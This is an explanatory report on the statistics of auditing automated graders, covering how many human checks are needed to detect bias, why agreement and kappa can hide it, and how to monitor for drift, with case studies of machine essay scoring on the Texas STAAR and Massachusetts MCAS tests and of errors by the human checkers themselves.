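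If 6% of a grader's decisions are false passes and 4% are false fails, it passes 2 percentage points more work than the humans would. The average that corrected the pass rate earlier also estimates this net bias, with the signs reversed so that a false pass counts as +1, a false fail as −1 and a correct decision as 0. The squares of these values average 0.10 because 10% of decisions are errors, so the variance is 0.10 − 0.02², or 0.0996.

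An audit can be wrong in two ways. It can report a bias that doesn't exist, and testing at the 5% level limits that to 5% of audits of an unbiased grader. It can also miss a real bias, and its power is the chance that it doesn't. At the 5% level, an estimate counts as evidence of bias if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates scatter around the true bias, and 80% of them lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below it. For 80% power, the true bias must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors from zero, which gives

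n = 2.8² × variance / bias² = 7.84 × 0.0996 / 0.0004 ≈ 1,950 checks

With 500 checks, the power would be only 29%. The table keeps the total error rate at 10% and varies the split:

| False passes | False fails | Net bias | Checks for 80% power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.5% | 4.5% | 1 point | 7,800 |
| 6% | 4% | 2 points | 1,950 |
| 7% | 3% | 4 points | 480 |
| 9% | 1% | 8 points | 115 |

Large biases take few checks to find. In the running example, about 90 checks would reveal the bias of the strict grader, whose pass rate is 9.9 points too low. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which tests whether language models favour their own answers to medical questions, needed about 114 observations for 90% power to tell a 65% win rate from an even 50%. A sample planned to detect that 15-point effect would usually miss a 2-point effect.

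The usual test for such pairs of verdicts is McNemar's test, which ignores the agreements and compares the two kinds of disagreement. With b false passes and c false fails, it computes

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

and counts a result beyond ±1.96 as significant. In 1,950 checks of the 6%/4% grader, a typical result is 117 false passes and 78 false fails, for a z of 2.8. In 400 checks it is 24 and 16, for a z of 1.3. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which compared ways of reducing judges' biases on 400 pairs of answers, asks readers to take a non-significant difference as "no evidence of effect at n=400" and not as proof of no effect.

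The test's power also depends on which version is used. *Judging the Judges* used a continuity correction, a small adjustment that makes the test more cautious. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that the corrected version and the exact conditional version have considerably less power than the plain version above.

Running the grader on more work doesn't replace these human checks. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) measured how many verdicts were needed to reliably reproduce a clear human preference in each of 23 pairs of AI systems. For every pair, 100 or fewer human votes were enough. One automated judge, Luna, failed on 16 pairs at every sample size tested, and Claude Opus failed on 8. On those pairs, the judge preferred the wrong system or had too weak a preference for either. Two other judges each failed on only one pair and often needed fewer verdicts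 than humans, so judges can be less noisy than people and still be wrong about particular comparisons.

### Why agreement and kappa can hide a bias

Agreement depends on the sum of false passes and false fails, while net bias depends on their difference. A grader with 5% false passes and 5% false fails has the same 90% agreement as one with 10% false passes and no false fails, but only the second has a net bias.

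Many studies report Cohen's kappa instead, which corrects for the agreement two raters would reach by chance. If Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected from two unrelated raters with the same pass rates, then

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

The correction helps with a grader that passes everything, whose kappa is zero however much good work there is. It does little to expose bias. With 72% good work, as in the running example:

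| False passes | False fails | Net bias | Agreement | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5% | none | 90% | 0.75 |
| 6% | 4% | +2 points | 90% | 0.75 |
| 10% | 0% | +10 points | 90% | 0.72 |
| 0% | 10% | −10 points | 90% | 0.78 |

The grader with the highest kappa fails 10 percentage points more of the work than it should. It passes 62% of the work, so it would agree with the humans by chance less often than a grader that passes 72%, and the same 90% agreement therefore gives it a higher kappa. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* discusses two paradoxes of kappa that come from the balance and symmetry of the raters' totals.

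Kappa also changes with the mix of work. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives an example in which two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes, or 88%. Kappa was 0.18 when 52 of the 53 agreements were "yes", and 0.77 when the agreements were split almost evenly. A rule such as "accept any grader with a kappa above 0.7" could therefore pass a grader on one batch and reject it on the next, even if the grader agreed with people equally often on both.

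Correlation between numerical scores can also miss a consistent bias, as it did with Sunkavalli's essay graders. In *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of language models' multilingual abilities, the average score from three judges correlated with the average from three humans at 0.78, somewhat above the correlation between individual humans (about 0.71). Yet the judges scored 0.21 points lower than the humans on average. The paper rightly notes that a constant offset doesn't affect a ranking when the same judges score every model. It would still affect who passes a fixed mark.

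Consistency is no better as a guide to whether a grader is biased. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found judges that almost always repeated their own verdicts but were severely biased towards answers in a particular position.

*Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, by Unell, Dullerud and colleagues, calculates how many human labels are needed to estimate a judge's agreement with people. This helps with planning, but a sample big enough to estimate agreement may be far too small to detect a 2-point bias. It is safer to report false passes and false fails separately.

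### Bias in one group, or in one of many graders

Suppose the 6%/4% grader is lenient only on essays from one group of students, who wrote 10% of the batch, and has no net bias on the rest. The bias over the whole batch is then 0.2 points, and finding it in the overall figure would take about 196,000 checks, almost twice the number of decisions in the running example. Finding the bias within the group takes 1,950 checks if the essays are drawn at random from that group alone, or about 19,500 if they are drawn from the whole batch, because only about a tenth of that sample would come from the group.

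Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, found the same dilution in simulated monitoring of AI answers on six topics, with a strong language model as the reference. When quality fell on one topic and one criterion, a test that pooled the topics never detected the drop, even when the reference model scored 30% of the answers. Separate tests for each topic detected it at the same budgets.

The rule of three also has to be applied to the number of checks in the group, not the total. If 3,000 checks find no fault but only 150 of them concern the group, the group's fault rate could still be 2%. Agreement between experts and language models can also vary widely between kinds of work. Kim cites research on empathic communication in which their weighted kappa ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 dimensions.

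Comparing the bias in two groups takes even more checks, because the auditor has to estimate two biases, and the variance of the difference is the sum of their variances. Detecting a 2-point difference takes about 3,900 checks in each group, or 7,800 in all. If the auditor tests each group separately, finding a significant bias in only one doesn't show that the biases differ, because that can easily happen when both groups have the same bias.

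UK AISI's *Skewed Score* offers a regression model that estimates such effects together, such as whether a judge favours long answers or a particular model's answers after accounting for other properties. A single model is tidier than dozens of separate comparisons, but the estimate for a group with few human checks will still have a wide interval.

Testing more graders makes a false alarm more likely. If a company tests 20 unbiased graders at the 5% level, using separate samples, the chance that at least one looks biased is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. For 20 graders, this raises the threshold for flagging bias from 1.96 to 3.02 standard errors, and detecting a 2-point bias then takes about 3,700 checks per grader. With 100 graders, it takes about 4,650 per grader. The number per grader grows slowly, but the total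 for 20 graders is about 74,000.

According to Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, showing with 95% confidence that one system's fault rate is below 1% takes 299 checks with no faults. For ten systems, it takes 528 such checks each to have 95% confidence that all ten rates are below 1%.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) searched for biases that language models don't mention in their reasoning. Because it tested many concepts, each test had to meet a significance threshold of about 0.1% instead of 5%. With 1,000 to 2,000 pairs of inputs per concept, it could reliably detect only effects of at least 4 to 5 points.

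It takes fewer checks to screen all the graders at the ordinary 5% level and then test the suspicious ones on a new sample. The second test needs a new sample because the results of the first checks are what made those graders look suspicious.

### Decisions from the same source

Twenty essays from one school may share a teacher, a topic and a style, and a grader that misreads one may well misread the others. Twenty such checks then tell an auditor less about schools in general than twenty checks at different schools. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. For m checks from each source, it is

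1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the correlation between the errors on two items from the same source. With 20 essays from each of 100 schools and a modest correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, so 2,000 checks are worth about 1,030 independent ones. If the correlation were 1, they would be worth 100. A programming benchmark can come close to that extreme, because a faulty test may reject every correct solution to its problem, however many solutions people check.

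Ameur and colleagues simulated a leaderboard on which eight AI systems of equal ability attempted 400 tasks, ten from each of 40 software repositories. Treating the tasks as independent led to a false finding that at least one system was better than another in 18.8% of the simulations, compared with 3.5% when the results were analyzed by repository.

If a lottery selects individual decisions from a finished batch, the draws are independent even if the errors are correlated, so the formulas hold for that batch without a correction for clustering. Auditors need the correction when they draw whole schools or repositories, or when they want to generalize to sources outside the batch.

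### Looking more than once

The calculations so far assume that auditors fix the number of checks in advance and look at the result once. In a running system, checks arrive every day and people look at the results repeatedly. An ordinary 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true bias at one planned look. Someone who looks five times at regular intervals, and raises an alarm the first time the 95% interval excludes zero bias, has about a 14% chance of a false alarm. The chance rises to 19% with ten looks, and with unlimited looks a false alarm will eventually occur.

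Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 streams of up to 3,000 AI agent runs, in which humans audited some of the runs, and recomputed the confidence interval for the agent's success rate after every run. The ordinary intervals contained the true rate every time in only 53.5% of the streams. Li ran a common industry check, a significance test on a sliding window of recent scores, and it raised a false alarm in 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

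If a team accepts only a few scheduled looks, it can fix this by dividing the permitted 5% among them and demanding very strong evidence at the early ones. *Biases in the Blind Spot* uses a well-known scheme of this kind, O'Brien–Fleming spending. With five looks, the scheme raises the maximum number of checks by only about 3%.

The statistician Abraham Wald devised a test that lets an auditor look at the results after every check. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether a grader is unbiased or has the 6%/4% leniency described earlier. The test uses only the disagreements, half of which are false passes if the grader is unbiased and 60% if it is lenient. The auditor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 1.2 (0.6/0.5) for each false pass and by 0.8 (0.4/0.5) for each false fail. The auditor stops and concludes that the grader is lenient if the score reaches 20, or that it isn't if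 the score falls to 0.21.

The upper limit works because, for an unbiased grader, the two multipliers are equally likely and average 1, so the score has no tendency to rise. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative score of this kind that starts at 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, no matter how often anyone looks. The lower limit keeps the chance of missing the 2-point bias at about 20%.

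By Wald's approximations, the test takes a little over 1,000 checks on average if the grader is lenient and about 700 if it is unbiased. A fixed sample used to detect only leniency, with the same error rates, takes about 1,540. An unlucky run of the test can take longer than that, and the test doesn't estimate how large the bias is.

A confidence sequence is a running interval that stays valid however often people look and whenever they stop. It can be built by tracking an imaginary gambler who bets against every possible value of the error rate, starting with a separate stake of 1 for each. Bets against the true value are fair, so by Ville's inequality the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning that stake into 20. At any moment, the confidence sequence consists of the values against which the gambler's stake is still below 20, so the true value has at least a 95% chance of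 never leaving it. In Ameur and colleagues' simulation, the confidence sequence always contained the true rate in 99.5% of the streams.

A confidence sequence gives a wider interval than a single planned look at the same number of checks. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, needed about 870 human labels on average to get a confidence sequence with a total width of ten percentage points on Chatbot Arena data. The strongest rival method needed 1,100. For a single planned look at a rate near 50%, the ordinary formula gives that width at 95% confidence with 385 labels and no help from a judge. Width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the confidence sequence is roughly 50% wider for the same number of labels. The extra width is a poor trade for an audit that ends on a fixed date, but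 it seems worth accepting for one that runs for months with no planned end.

### When the grader changes

A confidence sequence lets auditors look at the results as often as they like, as long as the rate they are estimating stays the same. If somebody updates the grader, the old checks measure the previous version, and including them can hide the change. Suppose 1,500 checks show no net bias, an update then makes the grader 4 points too lenient, and 500 more checks follow. The pooled estimate is a bias of about 1 point, which isn't significant with 2,000 checks. The 500 new checks alone would usually reveal the bias.

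After an announced update, the quickest step is to run the new version on work that people have already graded. This takes no human time and shows immediately whether the scores have moved, as they did in Sunkavalli's essays when one Claude model replaced another. The step is still necessary when the new model is stronger. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that stronger judges had smaller biases, but one of the better ones, MiniMax-M2.7, still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

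Vendors may also change a model without telling anyone, so Li proposes monitoring the judge permanently. A team sets aside some items with human labels, called anchors, and has the current judge rescore one of them at regular intervals. A betting process like the gambler's tracks the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels. If the scores on a dashboard fall, the anchors help show whether the work got worse or the judge became stricter. The anchors never change, so their scores would fall if the judge became stricter but not if the work got worse.

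Li tested this with real judge scores arranged into simulated streams. The change was a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which moved the average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Data | Anchors | How often the judge re-scored one | Runs that detected the switch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot answers | 50 | every 20 items | 4 of 60 |
| Chatbot answers | 200 | every 5 items | 60 of 60 |
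| Summaries | 50 | every 20 items | 4 of 60 |
| Summaries | 200 | every 5 items | 50 of 60 |

With the larger set, detection took a median of about 500 items on the chatbot answers, or about 100 re-scorings. False alarms occurred in 2 of 60 runs without a change. A classical alternative, the Page–Hinkley test, adds up deviations from the normal level and raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold. When Li set that threshold to give a similarly low false-alarm rate, the test caught the switch in only 8% of runs on the chatbot answers and 40% on the summaries.

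Anchors can reveal only changes in the grader. Suppose the grader stays the same but students begin to submit AI-written essays, which it overrates. Its scores on the old anchors won't change, even though its verdicts on new work have become worse. Only human checks of current work can reveal this, and how soon they do depends on the audit rate. Detecting a 4-point bias takes about 480 checks. The grader will make about 24,000 decisions in that time if 2% are audited, and about 2,400 if 20% are.

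## What did random checks show when machines graded school essays?

Texas and Massachusetts both use computers to grade essays on their state school tests, and in both states people score about one answer in ten as a check. The Texas sample shows in detail how the machine's scores compare with people's. In Massachusetts, a fault in 2025 led the computer to misgrade about 1,400 essays. The checks should have covered about 140 of them, but it was a teacher who noticed the fault.

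### How Texas picks answers for people to score

The Texas test is called STAAR (State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness). In spring 2024, students in grades 3 to 8 and in two high-school English courses gave 9,690,388 written answers on its reading and language arts papers. Each paper had two short questions, worth one or two points, and an essay worth up to ten: six for ideas and four for conventions such as grammar and spelling. A scoring engine from the company Cambium Assessment scored every answer. The state's technical report, Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, gives three reasons why an answer also went to a person:

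| Reason | Answers | Share of all answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random selection | 926,506 | 9.6% |
| The engine had low confidence in its score | 1,588,547 | 16.4% |
| The answer or its score looked unusual | 222,471 | 2.3% |
| Total | 2,737,524 | 28.2% |

The engine estimates how likely its score is to match a human's, and the tenth of answers with the lowest estimates go to people. The share in the table is higher than a tenth because Cambium rebuilt the engine after the test, and both versions flagged answers. Unusual answers included those full of words that weren't in the engine's training data.

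The human readers didn't see the engine's score, so it couldn't influence them. A second person read a quarter of the short answers and all of the essays, which shows how often people agree. An expert settled any disagreement on a short answer, and any gap of more than one point on either part of an essay. The human score then replaced the engine's as the student's final score.

Only the randomly selected answers can show how the engine performs overall. On short answers, it matched the final human score 87.1% of the time in the random sample and 72.5% of the time among the low-confidence answers. The low-confidence answers were harder for people too, with two human readers agreeing on 78.9% of them, compared with 84.8% in the random sample.

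The random selection excluded answers that the engine automatically scored as zero, and none of these went to a person. An answer got an automatic zero if it was blank, mostly copied from the reading passage or, on essays, no more than eight words long. These answers made up about 10% of all essays and nearly 16% of those in third grade. Most of the zeros are probably deserved, but the audit can't confirm that.

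### What Texas counts as good enough

Texas judges the engine by three measures that are common in educational testing:

| Measure | What it compares | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact agreement | How often the engine and the human give the same score | No more than 5.25 percentage points below the agreement between two humans |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | Agreement beyond chance, with large gaps counting more | No more than 0.10 below the figure for two humans |
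| Standardized mean difference | The gap between the average human score and the average engine score, in standard deviations | No more than 0.15 in either direction |

The agreement limit comes from a 2015 study by PARCC, a testing consortium, and the other two from a 2012 paper by Williamson, Xi and Breyer.

Quadratic weighted kappa is a version of Cohen's kappa for scores with several levels:

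weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared gap between the two scores) / (average squared gap if the scores were paired at random)

For essays, Texas requires a weighted kappa of at least 0.70 and sets no limit on exact agreement, because an essay's final score combines both human readers' scores and leaves no separate human score for comparison. Weighted kappa squares the gap between two scores, so a three-point gap counts nine times as much as a one-point gap.

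These limits allow a fair amount of error. Scores for ideas have a standard deviation of about two points, so the engine could average 0.3 points too high or too low on a six-point scale and still pass. The agreement limit is looser where people disagree more. On one fourth-grade question, two readers gave the same score only 68% of the time, so an engine that matched people 63% of the time would have passed.

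### What the random sample showed

All 24 questions met the limits on the full random sample. On short answers, the engine agreed with the final human score slightly more often than two human readers agreed with each other (87.1% against 84.8%). This can happen because the engine is trained on many readers' scores, so it may score more like a typical reader than any one reader does.

The 87.1% may be slightly too high, because Cambium had used about a quarter of the random sample to rebuild and test the engine, and an engine tends to do better on answers it has learned from. The report also gives 87.8% agreement on short answers that Cambium held back from the rebuilding. But those came mainly from answers on which two human readers had agreed, so they were probably easier than average. The best test would use only the 685,000 or so random answers that Cambium did not use in the rebuilding.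 Even if the engine matched people on every short answer it had learned from, which is very unlikely, its agreement on the rest would still be about 83%.

But the 87.1% includes low-confidence answers, where people replaced the engine's scores. The engine would match a human on about 90% of the short answers that kept its score, by a rough calculation from the report's averages.

The engine and the human disagreed much more on essays. They gave the same score 49% to 61% of the time and were more than one point apart 7% to 13% of the time, depending on the grade level and the part of the essay. Weighted kappa was still between 0.81 and 0.92, far above the limit. For the ideas score on tenth-grade essays, it was 0.87, although the two scores matched only half the time and differed by two or more points out of six on 12% of essays.

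A third-grade question worth two points shows why the choice of limit matters. The engine's scores averaged 0.91, while human scores averaged 0.81. With 34,273 answers in the sample, that difference is about 40 standard errors from zero, so the leniency is real. The engine still passed because the difference was only 0.13 standard deviations, which was within the limit. A larger sample would give a more precise estimate of the bias, but someone would still have to decide whether a tenth of a point is acceptable.

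Many students received zeros for their writing in the first round of computer-graded tests, in December 2023, and critics blamed the engine. In the random sample from spring 2024, the engine gave fewer zeros for ideas than people did on all eight essays. In fifth grade, people gave zeros to 47% of essays and the engine gave zeros to 38%. This is good evidence that the engine wasn't unusually harsh that spring, but the sample provides no evidence about the automatic zeros or the earlier test.

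Texas ran the same comparisons for boys and girls, for Black, Latino and white students, for students from poor families and for students still learning English. The smallest group had 115,773 answers in the sample, enough to detect a small bias. The engine's average score was within 0.05 standard deviations of the human average for every group and every type of question. One tenth-grade question narrowly missed the agreement limit for boys and for students learning English. Agreement between the engine and people on that question was lower than agreement between two humans, by 5.5 points for boys and 5.8 points for students learning English.

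Averages over several questions can hide biases that cancel out. On the third-grade essay, the engine graded conventions more strictly than people did, by 0.15 standard deviations for white students and 0.08 for Latino students. Compared with human scoring, this gave Latino students a slight advantage over white students.

### Why 13,300 raised scores are not an error rate

Schools that doubt a score can ask for a human to rescore it. Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, reports that requests on the reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. The state raised more than 13,300 scores in response to the 2026 requests. The engine had given 58% of the original scores and people the other 42%.

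About 21% of the 2026 requests succeeded. This rate and the 28% in 2025 cover only the tests that schools chose to send, and the rate varies a lot with their choices. According to The Dallas Morning News, it was 35% for Dallas in 2025 and about 70% for third-grade tests across the state. An agency official told one district that schools typically appeal only where a change is reasonably likely. Requests tripled in 2026, and the drop to 21% is consistent with schools starting to send less obvious cases.

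Because a rescore never lowers a score, some appeals succeed simply because graders disagree. In the 2024 random sample, the engine and the human gave different scores for ideas on about 46% of essays. Their averages were close, so the human score must have been higher on roughly half of those. If Texas had rescored randomly chosen essays under its appeal rules, it might have raised about 23% of them on the ideas score alone. The essays and the rescoring procedure in 2026 may differ, but a success rate of 21% isn't evidence that the engine has become worse.

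San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026), a reprint of Menchaca's article, reports more than 3.2 million students, so the state raised about 0.4% of the reading scores. Neither this figure nor the 0.2% in 2025 is an error rate.

The engine gave 58% of the scores that were later raised, and it does about 72% to 75% of the grading. Relative to the amount of grading each did, rescoring raised people's scores about twice as often as the engine's. That doesn't show that people are worse graders, because they get the answers on which the engine has low confidence, and those are harder for everyone. A fair comparison would also need the number of rescoring requests for each kind of score.

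When a Texas court rejected a lawsuit by school districts in July 2025, Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that a rescore can show whether the machine and a human agreed, but not necessarily which of them was right.

Still, appeals can point to a possible fault. Dallas sent about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring in 2025, and 85% came back higher, nearly 40% of them by four or more points out of ten. Ordinary disagreement would rarely produce gaps that large, even in cases a school had picked carefully. The state could investigate by counting how many third-grade essays in its random sample had gaps of four points or more.

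Texas later added another targeted check. In December 2025, the state began automatically rescoring essays when a student is within one point of the next performance level (Texas Education Agency, 2026). A state law requires automatic rescoring of some reading tests from the 2027–28 school year, but the agency started early. This puts human effort where a single point matters most. But it covers students just below a cutoff and not those just above it, so it will raise the number who reach each level even if the original scoring was unbiased.

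A 2026 review, separate from the appeals, gave about 27,200 students credit for very short typed answers, the Texas Tribune reported in September. For example, the state might decide to accept "ferst" for "first". The essay engine had graded none of those answers.

The state uses the engine mainly to save money. A 2023 redesign of STAAR multiplied the number of written answers by six or seven, and the agency estimates that scoring them all by hand would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year. The Austin Chronicle reported in 2026 that the agency had hired almost 10,000 fewer graders in 2024 than in 2023, when it had about 15,000, for a net saving of about $9.8 million. The staffing numbers are uncertain, because an agency official quoted in The Texas Tribune (2024) said the number of graders fell from about 6,000 to fewer than 2,000.

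### How 1,400 faulty essays can go unnoticed in a 10% check

In July 2025, a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell, Massachusetts, noticed that some students' essay scores on the state test didn't fit their essays. A district official regraded three of the essays. Two scores were off by one and two points. The third essay had received zero out of seven, and the official gave it a six.

The state traced this to a temporary technical fault that affected about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, according to Boston.com's report, *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*. The testing contractor had the affected essays rescored, and the state says it resolved the problem in early August.

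In Massachusetts, people checked 10% of the machine-graded essays in grades 3 to 8. People also score every essay in grade 10, according to the Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*. If the state picks the 10% at random, the sample should have included about 140 of the faulty essays, and the chance that it included none is practically zero.

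Boston.com's article doesn't explain why the check didn't detect the fault. It may have changed scores only after the comparison with human scores, or affected essays that the check didn't cover, like the automatic zeros in Texas. But even if the sample had included all 140 misscored essays, the usual statistics would hardly have changed.

To see why, suppose people check 75,000 essays, and the machine and human scores normally differ on 40% of all essays, by two or more points on 10% of all essays, and by four or more on 0.1%. The first two rates roughly match the Texas results for each part of an essay, while the third is a guess. Suppose also that the faulty essays resemble the three from Lowell, so that all have a wrong score, two-thirds are off by at least two points, and one-third are off by at least four. Three essays are a weak basis for these proportions, but enough for an illustration.

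| Gap between machine and human scores | Expected without the fault | Expected with the fault | Increase, in standard errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any gap | 30,000 | 30,084 | 0.6 |
| Two points or more | 7,500 | 7,579 | 1.0 |
| Four points or more | 75 | 122 | 5.4 |

The fault raises the overall disagreement rate from 40% to 40.1%, which is well within chance variation and far smaller than the changes caused by different essay topics. But it increases the number of gaps of four points or more by over 60%, which would be very unlikely to happen by chance. The list of 122 essays is also short enough for someone to read in full, and a group of good essays with a score of zero would be hard to miss.

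The Texas limits would not have caught this fault. Even if the machine otherwise agreed with people as often as two people agree with each other, the fault would have to affect about 65,000 of the 750,000 essays before exact agreement fell by more than 5.25 percentage points. The average score would move by 0.15 standard deviations only if about 75,000 essays were each scored three points too low.

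Counting large gaps works only if they are normally rare. If 1% of ordinary essays had gaps of four points or more, the sample would contain 750 of them even without the fault, and the fault would raise that count by only 1.7 standard errors. A state can find the normal rate from previous years' checks and choose a gap large enough to be rare.

Looking at the results by day could also help, since the fault was temporary. Suppose it affected only essays scored on one day, when the machine graded 15,000 and people checked 1,500. The 140 faulty essays would then make up 9% of that day's checks, and even the simple disagreement rate would rise from 40% to about 46%, an increase of more than four standard errors.

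The Lowell official suggested that checking 10% of essays may not be enough. The measure the state calculates from its checks matters at least as much as the number of essays checked. Under the same assumptions, checking 20% would increase the change in overall disagreement from 0.6 to 0.9 standard errors, and having people read all 750,000 essays would increase it to only about 2.0. Counting large gaps in the existing 10% sample instead would show a change of 5.4 standard errors.

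## What if the human checkers are wrong?

When the machine's score differs from the person's, Texas and Massachusetts count the difference against the machine. But people also make mistakes, and an audit that treats their scores as correct counts those mistakes as the machine's.

### How human mistakes inflate the machine's error rate

Suppose a pass-or-fail grader is wrong on 2% of decisions and the people who check it are wrong on 3%, independently. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

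0.02 × 0.97 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 0.0488

The audit therefore measures an error rate of about 4.9%, more than twice the true rate, and the human checker is wrong in 60% of the disagreements with the grader. With 2,000 checks, the 95% interval runs from about 3.9% to 5.8%, which does not include the true rate.

Write e for the machine's true error rate, h for the people's and D for the rate of disagreement. Then D = e(1 − h) + (1 − e)h, and solving for e gives

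e = (D − h) / (1 − 2h)

In the example this is (0.0488 − 0.03) / 0.94, or 2%. The result is very sensitive to h. If auditors assumed that people err on 2% of decisions, they would estimate the machine's error rate at 3%. If they assumed 4%, they would estimate it at 1%.

Auditors can't estimate the human error rate, h, from the disagreements alone, because a perfect grader checked by people who err 4.9% of the time would produce the same audit results. Choi and colleagues point out that, in general, one fallible label per item isn't enough to determine true accuracy without repeated labels, expert rulings or further assumptions. Estimating a human error rate of 3% to within one percentage point takes about 1,100 decisions whose correct answers are already known.

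Human mistakes do less damage to an estimate of the share of good work, because wrongly passed and wrongly failed items partly cancel out. If people pass 95% of good work and 5% of bad work, and 72% of the work is good, they pass 69.8% of all the work, 2.2 points below the true share of good work. Auditors who know those two rates can correct the human pass rate with the same Rogan–Gladen formula that they would use to correct a machine's. In this example, the correction widens the margin of error by about 11%.

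### When people and the machine make the same mistakes

The formula for e assumes that a person is no more likely to err on an item that the machine got wrong than on any other. Difficult or misleading work breaks that assumption, because it tends to fool both. They then agree, and the audit counts the decision as correct. If both are wrong on a share c of all decisions, the disagreement rate is e + h − 2c. With the same error rates as before (2% and 3%):

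| Share of the machine's errors that the person repeats | Disagreement | "Corrected" error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3% (independent errors) | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| 25% | 4.0% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 3.0% | 0% |
| 100% | 1.0% | −2.1% |

A negative error rate at least tells the auditors that something is wrong. Zero is more dangerous, because it looks like good news.

Showing human checkers the machine's verdict before they decide can lead them to repeat its mistakes. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured this influence in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*. Five crowdworkers labelled each of 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID vaccines, choosing themes from a list. Without help, a majority of the five chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had picked. When they could see GPT-4's suggestions, that rose to 81–87%, depending on how the screen presented them.

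Anyone who evaluated GPT-4 against the assisted labels would have greatly overrated it. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong and missing labels, was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. The workers also agreed with each other more with assistance, so close agreement between checkers doesn't show that they judged independently. But because the themes are partly a matter of interpretation, the experiment doesn't show how many of the borrowed labels were mistakes.

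*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) measured crowdworkers' accuracy against reference answers. The crowdworkers judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate, and some of them saw output from an AI fact-checker. On 280 sentences where the fact-checker had low confidence, people who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were 86% accurate when it was right, compared with 71% for people working alone. When it was wrong, they were significantly less accurate than people working alone, who were right 61.5% of the time.

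Workers who saw only the web pages and quotations the AI had found did better when the AI was right (79%) and no worse when it was wrong (64%). Even that benefit disappeared in a later round, when the workers had more practice.

The form checkers fill in can also bias their verdicts. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Half of them had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one, and this group rejected fewer figures. Their overall accuracy was no lower (68%, against 66% for the others), because they also rejected fewer correct figures. But a form that requires an explanation only when the checker overrules the grader probably makes the grader look more accurate than it is. People who were favourable towards AI missed more errors. A bonus for the most accurate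 tenth of checkers made no clear difference.

Random selection doesn't protect an audit from mistakes by the human checkers. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* reports 96% agreement between the automated judge and the brain-scan platform's developers. The developers compared each sampled item with the judge's recorded verdict, so they presumably knew the verdict when they decided, which may have inflated the agreement.

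### Rare faults, flagging attention and unclear rubrics

People often miss things that seldom occur. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original result. When the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues cut the share of images that contained a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to say that nothing was there, but rarity had no reliable effect on their ability to tell targets from other things. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners showed no reliable advantage over novices. The smaller studies reported larger effects, so the average may be exaggerated.

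If the same miss rates applied to an audit, it would take 427 checks instead of 321 to be 95% sure of finding a fault that affects 1% of decisions. Searching an image is a different task from reading an essay, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

How often checkers come across a fault also depends on what they are asked to do. In the running example, checkers who grade the work from scratch see failing work 28% of the time, while those who check the grader's verdicts for errors find one about 12% of the time, or perhaps 2% with a better grader. Hiding the verdict may therefore help checkers stay alert as well as independent.

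Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. They concluded in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* that wandering attention explains most misses of rare targets. This is only indirect evidence about tiredness. Practice, by contrast, can improve accuracy, as it did in Jain and colleagues' study, where unaided accuracy over all the sentences rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last.

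Two attentive people may still disagree because the rubric is unclear. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026), two reviewers used the same detailed rubric on 171 quiz answers and gave exactly the same score on only about 45% of them. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites a 2024 study by Shankar and colleagues that named a related problem, criteria drift, in which people refine their standards as they grade, partly in response to the work they see. A checker might then mark a grader's verdict as an error on Monday but accept the same verdict on Friday.

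No formula can correct for this, because h is the rate at which people depart from the right verdict, and here the rubric doesn't define the right verdict. Someone has to decide the disputed points and write the decisions into the rubric. Until then, a fairer standard for the machine is the agreement between two people, which is the standard Texas uses.

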